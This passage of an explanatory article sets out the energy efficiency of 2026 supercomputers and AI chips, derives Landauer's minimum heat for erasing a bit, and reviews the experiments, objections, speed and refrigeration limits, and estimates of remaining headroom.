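# Physical energy limits on computation and the efficiency gains left for learning machines

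## Energy per operation and what computers use in 2026

Every real computer uses energy to compute, and the laws of physics set lower limits on how much. A computer stores numbers as physical states, usually electric charge on wires and switches, and changing those states turns electrical energy into heat. The best-known limit dates from 1961, when Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release a small minimum amount of heat. Physicists have since derived other limits, including some on computing speed. Present computers are far from all these limits, though the gap depends on the machine and the limit.

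Machine learning has made the energy limits of computation more important in practice. It is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs get their behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. These programs need enormous amounts of arithmetic, and the data centres that perform it now draw gigawatts of power.

The energy a machine uses per operation, the number of operations a task needs, and the total power available can change independently, though discussions often confuse them. A company that halves the energy of a chatbot's reply may have built a better chip or found a way to produce the same reply with half the arithmetic. Doubling the size of a data centre doubles the work it does without making it more efficient.

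### Units and two identities

Energy is measured in joules, and power, the rate of using energy, is measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second. A kilowatt-hour, the unit on an electricity bill, is 3.6 million joules. The energies inside a chip are so small that they are measured in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule.

A bit is the smallest unit of information, a choice between 0 and 1. Computers store numbers as strings of bits, and the number of bits is called the precision. Floating-point (FP) numbers are stored as significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. An FP64 number takes up 64 bits, while FP16, FP8 and FP4 numbers take up 16, 8 and 4. One multiplication or addition of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Efficiency is usually measured in FLOP per joule (FLOP/J), which equals FLOP per second per watt.

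The natural unit for all these energies is kT, Boltzmann's constant multiplied by the absolute temperature, which sets the scale of random thermal motion. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit is about 0.7 kT. Real machines use far more energy per operation, so it is easier to express the gap in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million. Headroom is the ratio between the energy a machine uses per operation today and a stated physical limit, also expressed in orders of magnitude.

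Two identities tie the quantities together:

energy per task = operations per task × energy per operation

operations per second = power × FLOP/J

Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, allow an estimate of the energy used per operation in training. The model has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets from data. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token: two to compute an output and four to work out how each parameter should change. That gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta reported using 30.84 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time. At the chip's rated power of 700 watts, that comes to 7.8 × 10¹³ joules, or about 22 gigawatt-hours, which works out to 2.0 pJ per operation.

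Inference, the use of the finished model, needs only the two operations per parameter for each token, about 8 × 10¹¹ in all. At the same 2 pJ per operation, a token would take 1.6 joules and a 500-token reply about 0.2 watt-hours. Real inference often uses more energy, for reasons related to memory rather than arithmetic.

### Present machines

The TOP500 list has long ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by their speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a test that solves a very large system of linear equations in FP64. Solving n equations takes about (2/3)n³ operations, and dividing that number by the time taken gives the speed. The Green500 list ranks the same machines by operations per second per watt.

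LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, kept first place in November 2026 with 2.198 exaflop/s, or 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, according to TOP500 (2026). It draws 42.22 megawatts, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Ефект плато в ексафлопсну еру. Що показав 68-й рейтинг TOP500* (2026), while the American runner-up, El Capitan, draws 29.69 megawatts and reaches 1.809 exaflop/s. Dividing speed by power gives 52 billion FLOP/J for LineShine and 61 billion for El Capitan. The other two American machines of this class, Frontier and Aurora, reach 55 billion and 26 billion. The most efficient machine, KAIROS at the University of Toulouse, led the Green500 in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) with 73.28 billion FLOP/J, but it runs at about one seven-hundredth of LineShine's speed.

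No comparable public measurement exists for AI chips, so the figures below come from Nvidia, the maker. Nvidia rates each chip by its maximum power and its peak arithmetic speed at each precision, and the efficiency calculated from these ratings is a best case. The H100 dates from 2022, the Blackwell-generation B200 from 2024, and Rubin from 2026. Nvidia's preliminary specification for Rubin gave speeds but no power for the single chip. Trade reports in early 2026 put that power at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, so the efficiency figures for Rubin are ranges.

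| Machine | Precision | What the figure covers | FLOP/J | Energy per operation | In units of kT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | FP64 | sustained, whole machine | 52 billion | 19 pJ | 4.6 billion |
| El Capitan | FP64 | sustained, whole machine | 61 billion | 16 pJ | 4.0 billion |
| KAIROS | FP64 | sustained, whole machine, Green500 figure | 73 billion | 14 pJ | 3.3 billion |
| Nvidia H100 (700 W) | FP64 | peak, dense, chip | 96 billion | 10 pJ | 2.5 billion |
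| | FP16 | peak, dense, chip | 1.4 trillion | 0.71 pJ | 170 million |
| | FP8 | peak, dense, chip | 2.8 trillion | 0.35 pJ | 85 million |
| Nvidia B200 (1,000 W) | FP64 | peak, dense, chip | 37 billion | 27 pJ | 6.5 billion |
| | FP16 | peak, dense, chip | 2.3 trillion | 0.44 pJ | 110 million |
| | FP8 | peak, dense, chip | 4.5 trillion | 0.22 pJ | 54 million |
| | FP4 | peak, dense, chip | 9 trillion | 0.11 pJ | 27 million |
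| Nvidia Rubin (1,800–2,300 W) | FP16 | peak, dense, chip | 1.7–2.2 trillion | 0.45–0.58 pJ | 110–140 million |
| | FP8 | peak, dense, chip | 7.6–9.7 trillion | 0.10–0.13 pJ | 25–32 million |
| | FP4 | peak, dense, chip | 15–19 trillion | 0.05–0.07 pJ | 12–16 million |

The values in the table span nearly three orders of magnitude, mostly because the operations differ in precision. An FP64 operation and an FP4 operation each count as one FLOP, even though they involve different work.

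### Peak, sustained, dense and sparse

Most of Nvidia's headline speeds for the H100 and B200 are "sparse" figures, which assume that two of every four parameters are zero. The chip can then skip half of the multiplications, but Nvidia still counts them, which doubles the nominal speed. Few large models have that pattern of zeros, so the table uses the dense figures, which include only operations the chip performs. For Rubin, Nvidia also advertises an FP4 inference speed about 40% above the figure used here, but that higher speed relies on compressing data inside the chip.

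Programs also run below a chip's peak speed. The Llama training run used 2.0 pJ per operation on chips rated at 0.71 pJ at peak 16-bit speed, so it achieved about a third of their rated efficiency. The chips spent the rest of their time waiting for data or for one another, or doing work that the six-operation rule leaves out.

LineShine's published figures show where such a gap comes from. Each of its LX2 processors delivers 60.3 trillion FP64 operations per second at 690 watts, according to Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC'26*. That is 87 billion FLOP/J, against 52 billion for the whole machine. The machine has 13,789,440 cores at 304 per processor, or 45,360 processors. At full power they would draw 31.3 megawatts, about three quarters of the machine's total. The remaining quarter must go to the network, power conversion and everything else in the cabinets. The test also reaches only about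 80% of the machine's theoretical peak. Three quarters of 80% is 60%, which is the ratio of 52 to 87 and so accounts for the whole gap. These figures exclude the building's cooling plant, so the efficiency of the whole facility would be somewhat lower.

The Green500 lists some machines as more efficient than their listed speed and power imply. Dividing KAIROS's speed of 3.046 petaflop/s by its power of 46 kilowatts gives 66 billion FLOP/J, but its listed efficiency is 73 billion. For Capella, a machine in Dresden, the same division gives 54 billion against a listed 68 billion. The likely reason is that sites may submit a second run, tuned for low power instead of speed, and the Green500 ranks them by that run. The figures above for LineShine and El Capitan don't include such a gain, so KAIROS's real lead over El Capitan is probably nearer 9% than 20%.

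These figures come from HPL, which suits the hardware because it reuses each number many times once the chip has fetched it. Another benchmark, HPCG, uses each number only a few times, as many scientific programs do. LineShine leads that ranking too, with 22 petaflop/s, or 1% of its HPL speed. If the machine draws roughly its usual power during HPCG, each useful operation takes around 2,000 pJ, nearly all of it spent fetching data and waiting for it.

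### What fewer bits save

Shorter numbers take less energy to multiply and to move. A multiplier works roughly like multiplication on paper, forming a partial product for each pair of digits and adding them up, so its size and energy use grow with the square of the number of significant digits. FP64 has 53 significant bits, FP16 has 11 and the usual FP4 format has 2, which makes about 2,800, 120 and 4 partial products. The wires and registers that carry the numbers grow only in proportion to the numbers' length, so the energy use of a real circuit grows at a rate between the two. Mark Horowitz of Stanford University published figures in 2014 for an older manufacturing process, in which a 32-bit floating-point multiplication took 3.7 pJ and a 16-bit one took 1.1 pJ, a factor of 3.4 for half the bits.

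On the H100, going from FP64 to FP16 raises FLOP/J by a factor of 15, but halving the number length from FP16 to FP8 only doubles it. By then the multipliers are so small that most of the energy probably goes into everything around them.

Four bits allow only sixteen codes. In the common FP4 format, these represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, makes this workable by giving every block of sixteen numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average. Neural networks tolerate such coarse rounding because each output sums thousands of products, so many of the errors cancel, and because the chip keeps the running sum at a higher precision. Weather models and molecular simulations usually cannot tolerate it.

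Lower-precision arithmetic, which uses less energy, can sometimes help solve even problems that need a high-precision answer. In HPL-MxP, a variant of the supercomputer test, the machine solves the equations roughly at low precision and then refines the answer, step by step, to FP64 accuracy. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflop/s this way, 9.2 times its ordinary score, and LineShine reaches 7.92 exaflop/s, 3.6 times its ordinary score. If El Capitan draws about the same power in both tests, it uses 1.8 pJ per counted operation instead of 16, for an equally accurate answer. So at least some of the efficiency gain from using fewer bits is a gain in useful work. LineShine gains less, presumably because its processors are general-purpose, while El Capitan's chips include a graphics processor with large low-precision units.

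Most of the recent gain in AI chip efficiency between the H100 and the B200 came from using fewer bits per number. FLOP/J rose by a factor of 6.4 from the H100 at FP16 to the B200 at FP4, but only by a factor of 1.6 at a constant 16 bits. The remaining factor of 4 came from halving the number length twice, which accounts for three quarters of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

How much of Rubin's efficiency gain over the H100 comes from shorter numbers depends on which precision is held fixed. At FP16, Rubin is at most 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, and at the higher of its reported power figures it is less efficient than the B200. By that comparison, shorter numbers account for more than four fifths of the improvement up to FP4. At 8 bits, however, Rubin is about three times as efficient as the H100, and the step from 8 bits to FP4 accounts for only about 40% of the gain. The results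 differ because Nvidia used Rubin's extra transistors for 8-bit and 4-bit units and left the 16-bit units nearly unchanged. The 8-bit comparison seems the fairer guide to what better circuits and manufacturing can do, because the designers were still trying to improve the 8-bit units.

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave a similar breakdown in a 2023 talk. He split a thousandfold rise in the speed of the company's chips over about ten years into four factors: 16 from shorter number formats, 12.5 from instructions that do more arithmetic at a time, 2.5 from better manufacturing and 2 from sparsity. The power each chip used roughly tripled over the same period, so energy per operation fell by a factor closer to 300.

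### Why FP64 efficiency has stood still

While low-precision efficiency was multiplying, the best efficiency on the Green500 hardly rose. JEDI, a German test system, ranked first in November 2024 (TOP500, 2024) and still did in June 2025, with 72.73 billion FLOP/J (Tom's Hardware, *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500*). A year later, KAIROS reached 73.28 billion, an improvement of 0.8%. The leader of the first Green500, in 2007, reached 0.36 billion, so the best figure doubled about every two years between 2007 and 2024.

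The immediate cause is that most machines on the list still use the same chips. JEDI and KAIROS both use Nvidia's Grace Hopper, which combines an H100-type graphics processor with a general-purpose processor. Every machine in the June 2026 top ten runs on Grace Hopper, the H100 itself or AMD's MI300A, all of which were on the market by 2023. Machines that use the same generation of chips differ only slightly in efficiency. Larger machines tend to score slightly lower than small ones of identical design, which partly explains why KAIROS ranks above ROMEO-2025, a larger machine of the same design.

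Newer chips have not displaced them because most are no better at FP64 and some are much worse. *Nvidia's green500 dominance continues as France's Kairos super takes efficiency title* (2025) points to these regressions as a threat to Nvidia's place on the list. The B200 delivers 37 trillion FP64 operations per second, compared with 67 trillion for the H100, and uses more power. Its successor, the B300, delivers little more than 1 trillion. AMD also cut back. Its MI355X of 2025 has less than half the FP64 matrix speed of the MI300X of 2023, at nearly twice the power. Silicon area is scarce, and a 64-bit multiplication unit, which customers who train language models don't need, takes up room that could hold many 4-bit ones.

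These customers now dominate the market. Only 27 machines were new to the TOP500 in November 2026, the lowest number on record. The list's organisers see growth moving to "AI factories", according to 翁 (2026) in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*. The same article cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the AI chips now installed equal more than 15 million H100s. At the H100's FP64 rating, that would be about 50 times the combined HPL score of all 500 supercomputers. James (2026), in *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, also describes Western laboratories as building for mixed-precision arithmetic and no longer for FP64 rankings.

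So the plateau reflects what chipmakers chose to build and is weak evidence of a physical barrier. Two developments could end the plateau. AMD has announced the MI430X, a chip for scientific computing that keeps full FP64 hardware. Nvidia is relying on emulation, in which software splits each 64-bit number into several short slices, multiplies the slices on the low-precision units and adds up the results. Nvidia advertises about 200 trillion FP64-equivalent matrix operations per second for Rubin with emulation, against 33 trillion from the chip's own FP64 units. At Rubin's reported power levels, the emulated rate works out to 87 to 111 billion FLOP/J, about what the H100 already achieved.

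### The long trend

In the standard history, published in 2011, Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher then at Stanford, and colleagues plotted the number of computations per kilowatt-hour for machines from 1946 onwards, running at full load. They found that it had doubled about every 1.5 years, a pattern now known as Koomey's law. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of AMD later found that the pace had slowed after 2000 to a doubling about every 2.7 years. Efficiency grows by a factor of about 100 per decade at the old rate and about 13 at the new one. Over the 26 years from 2000 to 2026, the old rate would have produced a gain more than 100 times larger than the slower rate does.

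AI chips have improved somewhat faster than that. Epoch AI estimated in October 2024 that the energy efficiency of leading machine-learning hardware was growing by 40% a year, or doubling about every two years. Such estimates depend heavily on numerical precision. Between the H100 and the B200, two years apart, efficiency at a constant 16 bits grew at a rate that would double it every three years, close to Koomey's slower rate. Comparing the H100 at FP16 with the B200 at FP4 gives a doubling every nine months. That faster pace can't continue for long, because designers can halve four bits only twice before reaching one.

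## The least heat that erasing a bit can release

Landauer's bound holds for any memory, whatever its material, and we can derive it using the simplest one, a single particle that can sit in either of two places. Most laboratory tests use the same arrangement.

### Two wells become one

A particle can store a bit by sitting in one of two energy dips, called potential wells, with a barrier between them. The left well stands for 0 and the right well for 1. The surroundings, called a heat bath, have temperature T, and their molecules constantly jostle the particle. If the barrier is much higher than kT, the jostling almost never carries the particle across, so the device keeps its bit.

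Entropy measures how widely a system's probability spreads over its possible states. If the particle is in the left well with probability p₀ and in the right well with probability p₁, the choice of well contributes

S = −k (p₀ ln p₀ + p₁ ln p₁).

A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2. The particle's jiggling inside a well adds more entropy, but in a symmetric device it adds the same amount in either well, so it doesn't affect the change in entropy when the bit is erased.

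Resetting the bit to 0 means bringing the particle to the left well wherever it started. The procedure can't begin by checking which well the particle is in, because the answer would have to go into another memory, which would then need erasing. So one sequence of steps has to work in both cases:

1. Lower the barrier, so that the particle wanders over both wells.
2. Tilt the landscape, so that the particle drifts to the left.
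3. Raise the barrier.
4. Remove the tilt.

The landscape is now as it was at the start, and so is the particle's average energy, which means that all the work put in has left as heat, Q. The particle is certainly in the left well, so S has fallen from k ln 2 to zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of particle and bath cannot fall on average, so the bath must have gained at least k ln 2. A bath at temperature T that absorbs heat Q gains entropy Q/T, and therefore

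Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At 300 K the bound is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Calculating the work directly gives the same answer. With the barrier down, the particle behaves like a gas of one molecule in a box of volume V, with an average pressure of kT/V. Slowly compressing that gas into half the box takes kT ln 2 of work. The deeper reason for this limit is that the laws of motion never merge two different states of the world into one. If the memory ends up the same from either start, the difference between the starts must remain in the motions of the bath's molecules.

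If the reset succeeds with probability p, the bound becomes kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]. At 99% success this is 0.64 kT, so tolerating a few errors saves little. The bound also changes if the wells differ in width. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, describes an experiment with such wells in which erasure took less than kT ln 2. A particle that ends up in a wider well has more room to move, which offsets some of the lost entropy. But writing new data then requires squeezing the particle back into the narrow well about half the time, which uses up the energy saved during erasure.

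### Logical and thermodynamic irreversibility

An operation is logically irreversible if its outputs don't determine its inputs. It is thermodynamically irreversible if it raises the total entropy of the device and its surroundings. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* that these properties are separate. A very slow reset of a random bit is logically irreversible but thermodynamically reversible, because the bath gains exactly the entropy that the bit loses. Running the steps backwards would turn kT ln 2 of heat back into work and leave the bit random again. A NOT gate in an ordinary chip is logically reversible, since its output determines its input, but thermodynamically irreversible, since it turns far more than kT of energy into heat.

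Computers rarely erase random bits, however, as Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM who developed much of this theory, pointed out in *Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation and Maxwell's demon* (2003). Most of the bits that a processor discards are results it has just calculated, which anyone with the program and its input could predict. Erasing such a bit still heats the processor's surroundings but doesn't reduce uncertainty about the data, so total entropy rises. A machine that undid its calculations instead of erasing the results could in principle avoid this waste.

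For an operation on several bits, D'Ambrosia and colleagues give the minimum as

energy ≥ kT ln 2 × (H_in − H_out),

where H_in and H_out are the Shannon entropies of the inputs and outputs, that is, the average information they carry in bits. The formula describes a device that clears its inputs after use and keeps only the output.

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. With random inputs there are four equally likely cases, so H_in is 2 bits. The output is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 three quarters of the time, so H_out is 0.81 bits and the gate loses 1.19 bits. Considering each output separately gives the same result. If the output is 1, both inputs must have been 1, so no information is lost. If the output is 0, three input pairs are possible, so log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, are lost. This happens three quarters of the time, so the average loss is 1.19 bits. The minimum heat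 for this loss is 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An XOR gate, which outputs 1 if its inputs differ, loses exactly 1 bit, and a NOT gate loses none. A full adder, the circuit that adds three bits and outputs a two-bit total, also loses 1.19 bits.

These figures assume random inputs. If the inputs are partly predictable, H_in is smaller and so is the minimum, but only a device designed for those probabilities can reach it. Any other device releases extra heat, which D'Ambrosia and colleagues call the mismatch cost.

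### Experiments

Nobody tested the bound directly for fifty years, because 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules is far too little heat for a thermometer to detect. Physicists eventually found that they could calculate the work and heat from the known forces on a particle and a film of its path, without measuring any change in temperature.

Antoine Bérut and colleagues reported the first direct test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full. They trapped a silica bead two micrometres across in water, using a laser that switched ten thousand times a second between two spots about a micrometre apart, which created two wells. At high laser power, the barrier between the wells was more than 8 kT. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser until the barrier was 2.2 kT, moved the water cell at a steadily increasing speed so that drag pushed the bead towards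 the chosen well, and then restored the laser power. They calculated the heat by multiplying the drag force by the bead's displacement and adding this up along its path. They repeated the erasure a few hundred times at each setting. The average heat fell as they lengthened the push, and a fit extended to infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, compared with a predicted 0.69 kT.

The bead sometimes escaped from the right well before the barrier was back up, and the fit used only the runs in which the push had succeeded. At one 40-second setting, the push succeeded only 80% of the time, and the average heat released over all runs was 0.26 kT. That is below kT ln 2 but above 0.19 kT, the minimum for a reset that succeeds 80% of the time. The bound applies only to the average. Some single runs released less heat than the bound, and a few absorbed heat, because the jostling happened to push the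 bead the right way.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure with a different kind of trap. A camera located a 200-nanometre fluorescent particle every 10 milliseconds, and a computer applied the electrical force the particle would have felt there in an imaginary double well. The barrier was 13 kT, high enough to prevent stray hops between the wells. Erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT in the slow limit. They then raised and lowered the barrier the same way without the tilt, so the particle ended up in either well at random and the number of possible states stayed at two. That took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. This control is probably the best evidence that the heat comes from merging two states into one and not from moving the barrier.

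*Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits* (Hong, Lambson and colleagues, 2016) reports a test on hardware much closer to computer memory than beads in water. The team used flat magnets less than 100 nanometres across, each of which stores a bit in the direction of its magnetisation. One magnetic field removed the barrier between the two directions, and a second field, at right angles, chose the final one. The team tracked the magnetisation of about 10,000 magnets at a time with reflected laser light and calculated the heat from how far the magnetisation lagged behind the fields. Runs between 300 and 400 K gave 4.2 ± 0.9 zeptojoules (10⁻²¹ joules) per bit, and five trials at room temperature gave 6.09 ± 1.43, while the bound at 300 K is 2.9. These results are 1.5 and 2.2 standard deviations above the bound, so this test is much looser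 than those with beads. Hong and colleagues attribute most of the excess to magnets that were about one degree out of line. They also didn't randomise the bits beforehand, arguing that the first step removes any trace of the starting direction.

In *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2018) erased a bit stored in a single calcium ion. The bit was two of the ion's internal energy levels, and the heat bath was the ion's own vibration, at tens of millionths of a degree above absolute zero. A 33-microsecond laser pulse reset the bit and passed energy to the vibration. A bath this small changes noticeably during the erasure, so the team tested an exact equation instead of Landauer's inequality. In this equation, the heat divided by kT equals the entropy that the bit loses, plus a term for the correlation between bit and bath, plus a term for how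 far the bath has moved from its starting state. The two sides agreed, and the heat divided by kT was well above the entropy that the bit lost. Since the equation holds for any quantum evolution from this kind of starting state, the agreement mainly confirms that the team controlled the ion well.

*Bridging the Band Gap* (Tye, Hofmann and Stanley-Marbell, 2021) mistakenly cites the ion experiment for a "quantum Landauer limit" of 1.7 × 10⁻²⁸ joules. That is the value Yan and colleagues printed for one quantum of the ion's vibration, but their stated frequency gives 6.7 × 10⁻²⁸ joules. Either value is tiny only because the ion was so cold. At room temperature, the Landauer limit is no lower for a quantum memory than for any other memory.

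The most precise results come from a microscopic cantilever, a springy strip whose tip moves by about a nanometre under thermal motion alone. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used fast electrical feedback to give it two wells separated by a 12.5 kT barrier. Members of the team had earlier matched the bound to within 1% with the same kind of device, in erasures that took about a fifth of a second, compared with tens of seconds for the bead.

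All these figures count only the work done on the memory itself. Bérut's 15-milliwatt laser beam delivered 0.6 joules during a 40-second push, about 2 × 10²⁰ times the heat the team was trying to measure.

### The charge of circularity

Some philosophers of physics reject the usual proofs of Landauer's principle. John Earman and John Norton of the University of Pittsburgh set out the main objection in *Exorcist XIV: The Wrath of Maxwell's Demon* (1998–99). Maxwell's demon is an imaginary creature that lowers the entropy of a gas without doing any work, by sorting fast molecules from slow ones. Physicists had come to explain its failure with Landauer's principle. The demon has to record what it sees, and erasing the record produces at least as much entropy as the sorting removed. Earman and Norton argue that if the demon's memory obeys the second law, the demon fails by assumption, and information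 adds nothing to the explanation. If the memory might not obey the second law, they argue, nobody can derive Landauer's principle from that law, and the principle needs independent support that it doesn't have.

In *Eaters of the Lotus* (2005), Norton added that the proofs miscount entropy. A memory holding unknown data is still in only one of its two wells. The usual derivation treats it as if it were spread over both, like a gas, and so gives it k ln 2 of entropy that in Norton's view has no thermodynamic meaning.

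Bennett conceded part of this in the 2003 paper, accepting that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law. But Bennett argued that it is still useful because it identifies erasure as the step of a computation that must release heat. Earlier physicists had thought that step was measurement.

In *The connection between logical and thermodynamic irreversibility* (2007), James Ladyman and colleagues addressed the objection that earlier arguments miscounted entropy. One of their proofs starts from Kelvin's version of the second law, under which no repeatable process can have the sole effect of turning heat from a single bath into work. In simplified form, the particle is known to start in the left well. It expands slowly into both wells while pushing against a movable wall, which yields kT ln 2 of work. The barrier is then put back, leaving the particle in one well or the other,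 but nobody knows which. Finally, the particle is reset to the left well. If the reset took less than kT ln 2 of work on average, the whole cycle would turn heat into work and do nothing else, which Kelvin's law forbids. The proof doesn't require assigning an entropy to the unknown bit.

This assumes the second law from the start, so it doesn't escape the dilemma for anyone who wants to explain why demons fail. The assumption seems harmless for an energy limit, because a device that erased bits below the bound would also be an engine that runs on heat from the air. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) goes further, treating the principle as a rigorous result of statistical physics and the experiments as added reassurance. The experiments alone can't settle the argument, because they show only that a handful of devices approach the bound and that none has gone below it.

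A later argument by Norton matters more for engineering. Thermal fluctuations disturb every step of a molecular-scale procedure, including raising and lowering barriers, so driving each step to completion should release heat. Norton's formula gives about 3 kT per step for odds of 20 to 1 that the step completes. In the experiments, a large laser or magnet drove the steps, and nobody counted the energy it lost. If Norton is right, kT ln 2 is a valid minimum that no complete machine can reach. The extra heat per bit might still be small, since one clock signal can drive a billion bits at once.

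### Reliability

A memory is useful only if its bits keep their values. The chance that thermal motion carries a particle over a barrier of height E is roughly exp(−E/kT) per attempt. For Bérut's bead, raising the barrier from 2.2 to 8 kT lengthened the typical time between hops from about 10 seconds to about 3,000 seconds, a factor of 300, close to the 330 the formula predicts.

Computers need much higher barriers. A chip with ten billion bits, each exposed to a possible error a billion times a second for ten years, has about 3 × 10²⁷ chances of an error. To expect fewer than one, exp(−E/kT) has to be below about 3 × 10⁻²⁸, so E must be at least 63 kT, which is 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 91 times the Landauer bound. The exact assumptions matter little because E grows only with the logarithm of the number of chances. A thousand times as many bits would add only 7 kT.

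The barrier's energy doesn't have to become heat. Bérut and colleagues calculated that slowly lowering a barrier and raising it again releases no heat on average. Jun and colleagues erased a bit behind a 13 kT barrier using 0.71 kT of energy. But ordinary transistors turn the energy that protects a bit into heat almost every time they switch. For machines that work this way, the practical minimum is tens of kT per erasure.

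It also isn't clear how reliable an erasure near the bound can be. In simulations of the bead experiment, a final barrier of 8 kT gave about 94% success and a barrier of 15 kT about 99%. In *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*, Neri and López-Suárez (2016) came close to the bound with a micro-mechanical bit and related the heat it released to its error rate. Slow erasures by Barros and colleagues failed less than once in a thousand attempts. A processor that failed even once in a trillion operations would be useless for most purposes, and no experiment near the bound has been large enough to test for an error rate that low.

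### Speed

Erasure reaches the bound only if it is infinitely slow. Dragging a particle a distance d through a fluid in time τ takes a force of about γd/τ, where γ is the friction coefficient, and so releases about γd²/τ of heat. Halving the time doubles this extra heat.

Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, worked out the least possible work for a given duration, assuming that the experimenter can shape the potential at will:

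ln 2 + Var(x)/(2Dτ) ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2Var(x)/(Dτ).

Here Var(x) is the variance of the particle's starting position, which grows with the square of the distance between the wells, and D is the particle's diffusion coefficient, equal to kT/γ. The extra terms on the two sides differ by a factor of four because a slow erasure has to move the particle all the way to the middle of the other well, while a fast one only has to push it just past the dividing line and let it settle later. Halving the distance cuts the friction loss to a quarter.

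The general form of this result comes from optimal transport, a theory that began in 1781 when the French mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand with the least effort. In place of sand, physicists move probability. The Wasserstein distance 𝒟 between two probability distributions is the root-mean-square distance that the probability must travel under the best possible plan. The bound is then

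W ≥ kT ln 2 + γ𝒟²/τ.

For two narrow wells a distance L apart, half the probability travels L and the other half stays in place, so 𝒟² = L²/2. *Minimally dissipative multi-bit logical operations* (2025) points out that the result of Proesmans and colleagues is the one-dimensional case of this bound and extends the method to two-bit logic. *Thermodynamic Unification of Optimal Transport* (2022) derives similar bounds for quantum systems and for systems that jump between discrete states.

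In *Experimentally achieving minimal dissipation via thermodynamically optimal transport*, Oikawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) were the first to reach the bound in a finite time. They built optical tweezers that could produce almost any potential shape and moved a half-micrometre particle so that each part of its probability distribution travelled at constant speed. Over thousands of repetitions, the work of erasure matched the formula. When they tried a procedure with two different speeds, the extra heat still varied as 1/τ but stayed above the minimum, so the 1/τ pattern in earlier experiments doesn't show that they were efficient. Proesmans and colleagues estimated that the extra heat was about 3 times the optimum in Jun's experiment and nearly 6 times in Bérut's.

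In devices with little friction, such as the cantilever, very fast erasure leaves no time for heat to escape, so the memory itself warms up. The part of the work that doesn't depend on speed then rises from 0.69 kT to about 1 kT, but the total grows more slowly with speed than it does for slow erasures. Barros and colleagues trained a neural network on a simulated cantilever to find good erasure procedures, then ran them on the real one. In just under a millisecond, the learned procedure erased the bit with a quarter of the work of the hand-designed one. At speeds where the hand-designed procedure broke down, the learned procedures failed between 0.1% and 1% of the time.

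The extra heat released by erasing a bit quickly depends heavily on what is moving. For Bérut's bead it was about 8 kT for a one-second push. An electron is far more mobile, so it releases much less. With a diffusion coefficient of 10 square centimetres per second, a plausible value for a silicon transistor, and wells 10 nanometres apart, the formula gives an extra 0.00005 kT for an erasure lasting a nanosecond. The transport bound alone therefore doesn't explain why chips running at billions of cycles per second use so much energy. Real chips store each bit as many electrons spread along wires, and no circuit can shape a potential as freely as the formula assumes.

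### Refrigeration

The bound is proportional to temperature, so cooling the computer looks like an easy way to lower it. At 4 K, erasing a bit can release as little as 3.8 × 10⁻²³ joules, 75 times less than at 300 K. But the heat then has to get out of the cold chamber, and pumping heat from cold to warm takes work. For an ideal refrigerator, the work needed to move heat Q from temperature T_cold to T_hot is

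W = Q (T_hot/T_cold − 1).

Adding the original heat gives a total of Q × T_hot/T_cold. Since Q is kT_cold ln 2, the total is kT_hot ln 2, whatever the temperature of the chamber. At 4 K, an ideal refrigerator uses 74 times the energy of the erasure, which brings the total back to 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In practice, even large helium refrigerators need more than three times the ideal work.

The same argument applies to the energy needed for reliability, because the barrier is also a multiple of kT. Cooling can still save energy by reducing losses that don't scale with temperature, such as those from the resistance of wires, which disappears in a superconductor. The temperature of the place where the heat finally ends up sets the minimum for erasure. A computer in space that shed its heat at 30 K would have a minimum one-tenth that of a computer on Earth, without needing a refrigerator.

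### From erased bits to FLOP

Comparing the bound with real chips requires an estimate of how many bits a floating-point operation erases. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimated about 10 in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it discards 8 bits. They added a little for intermediate results and rounded to 10. At about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, that allows 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. They put present chips at about 10¹³ FLOP/J, roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude below the limit.

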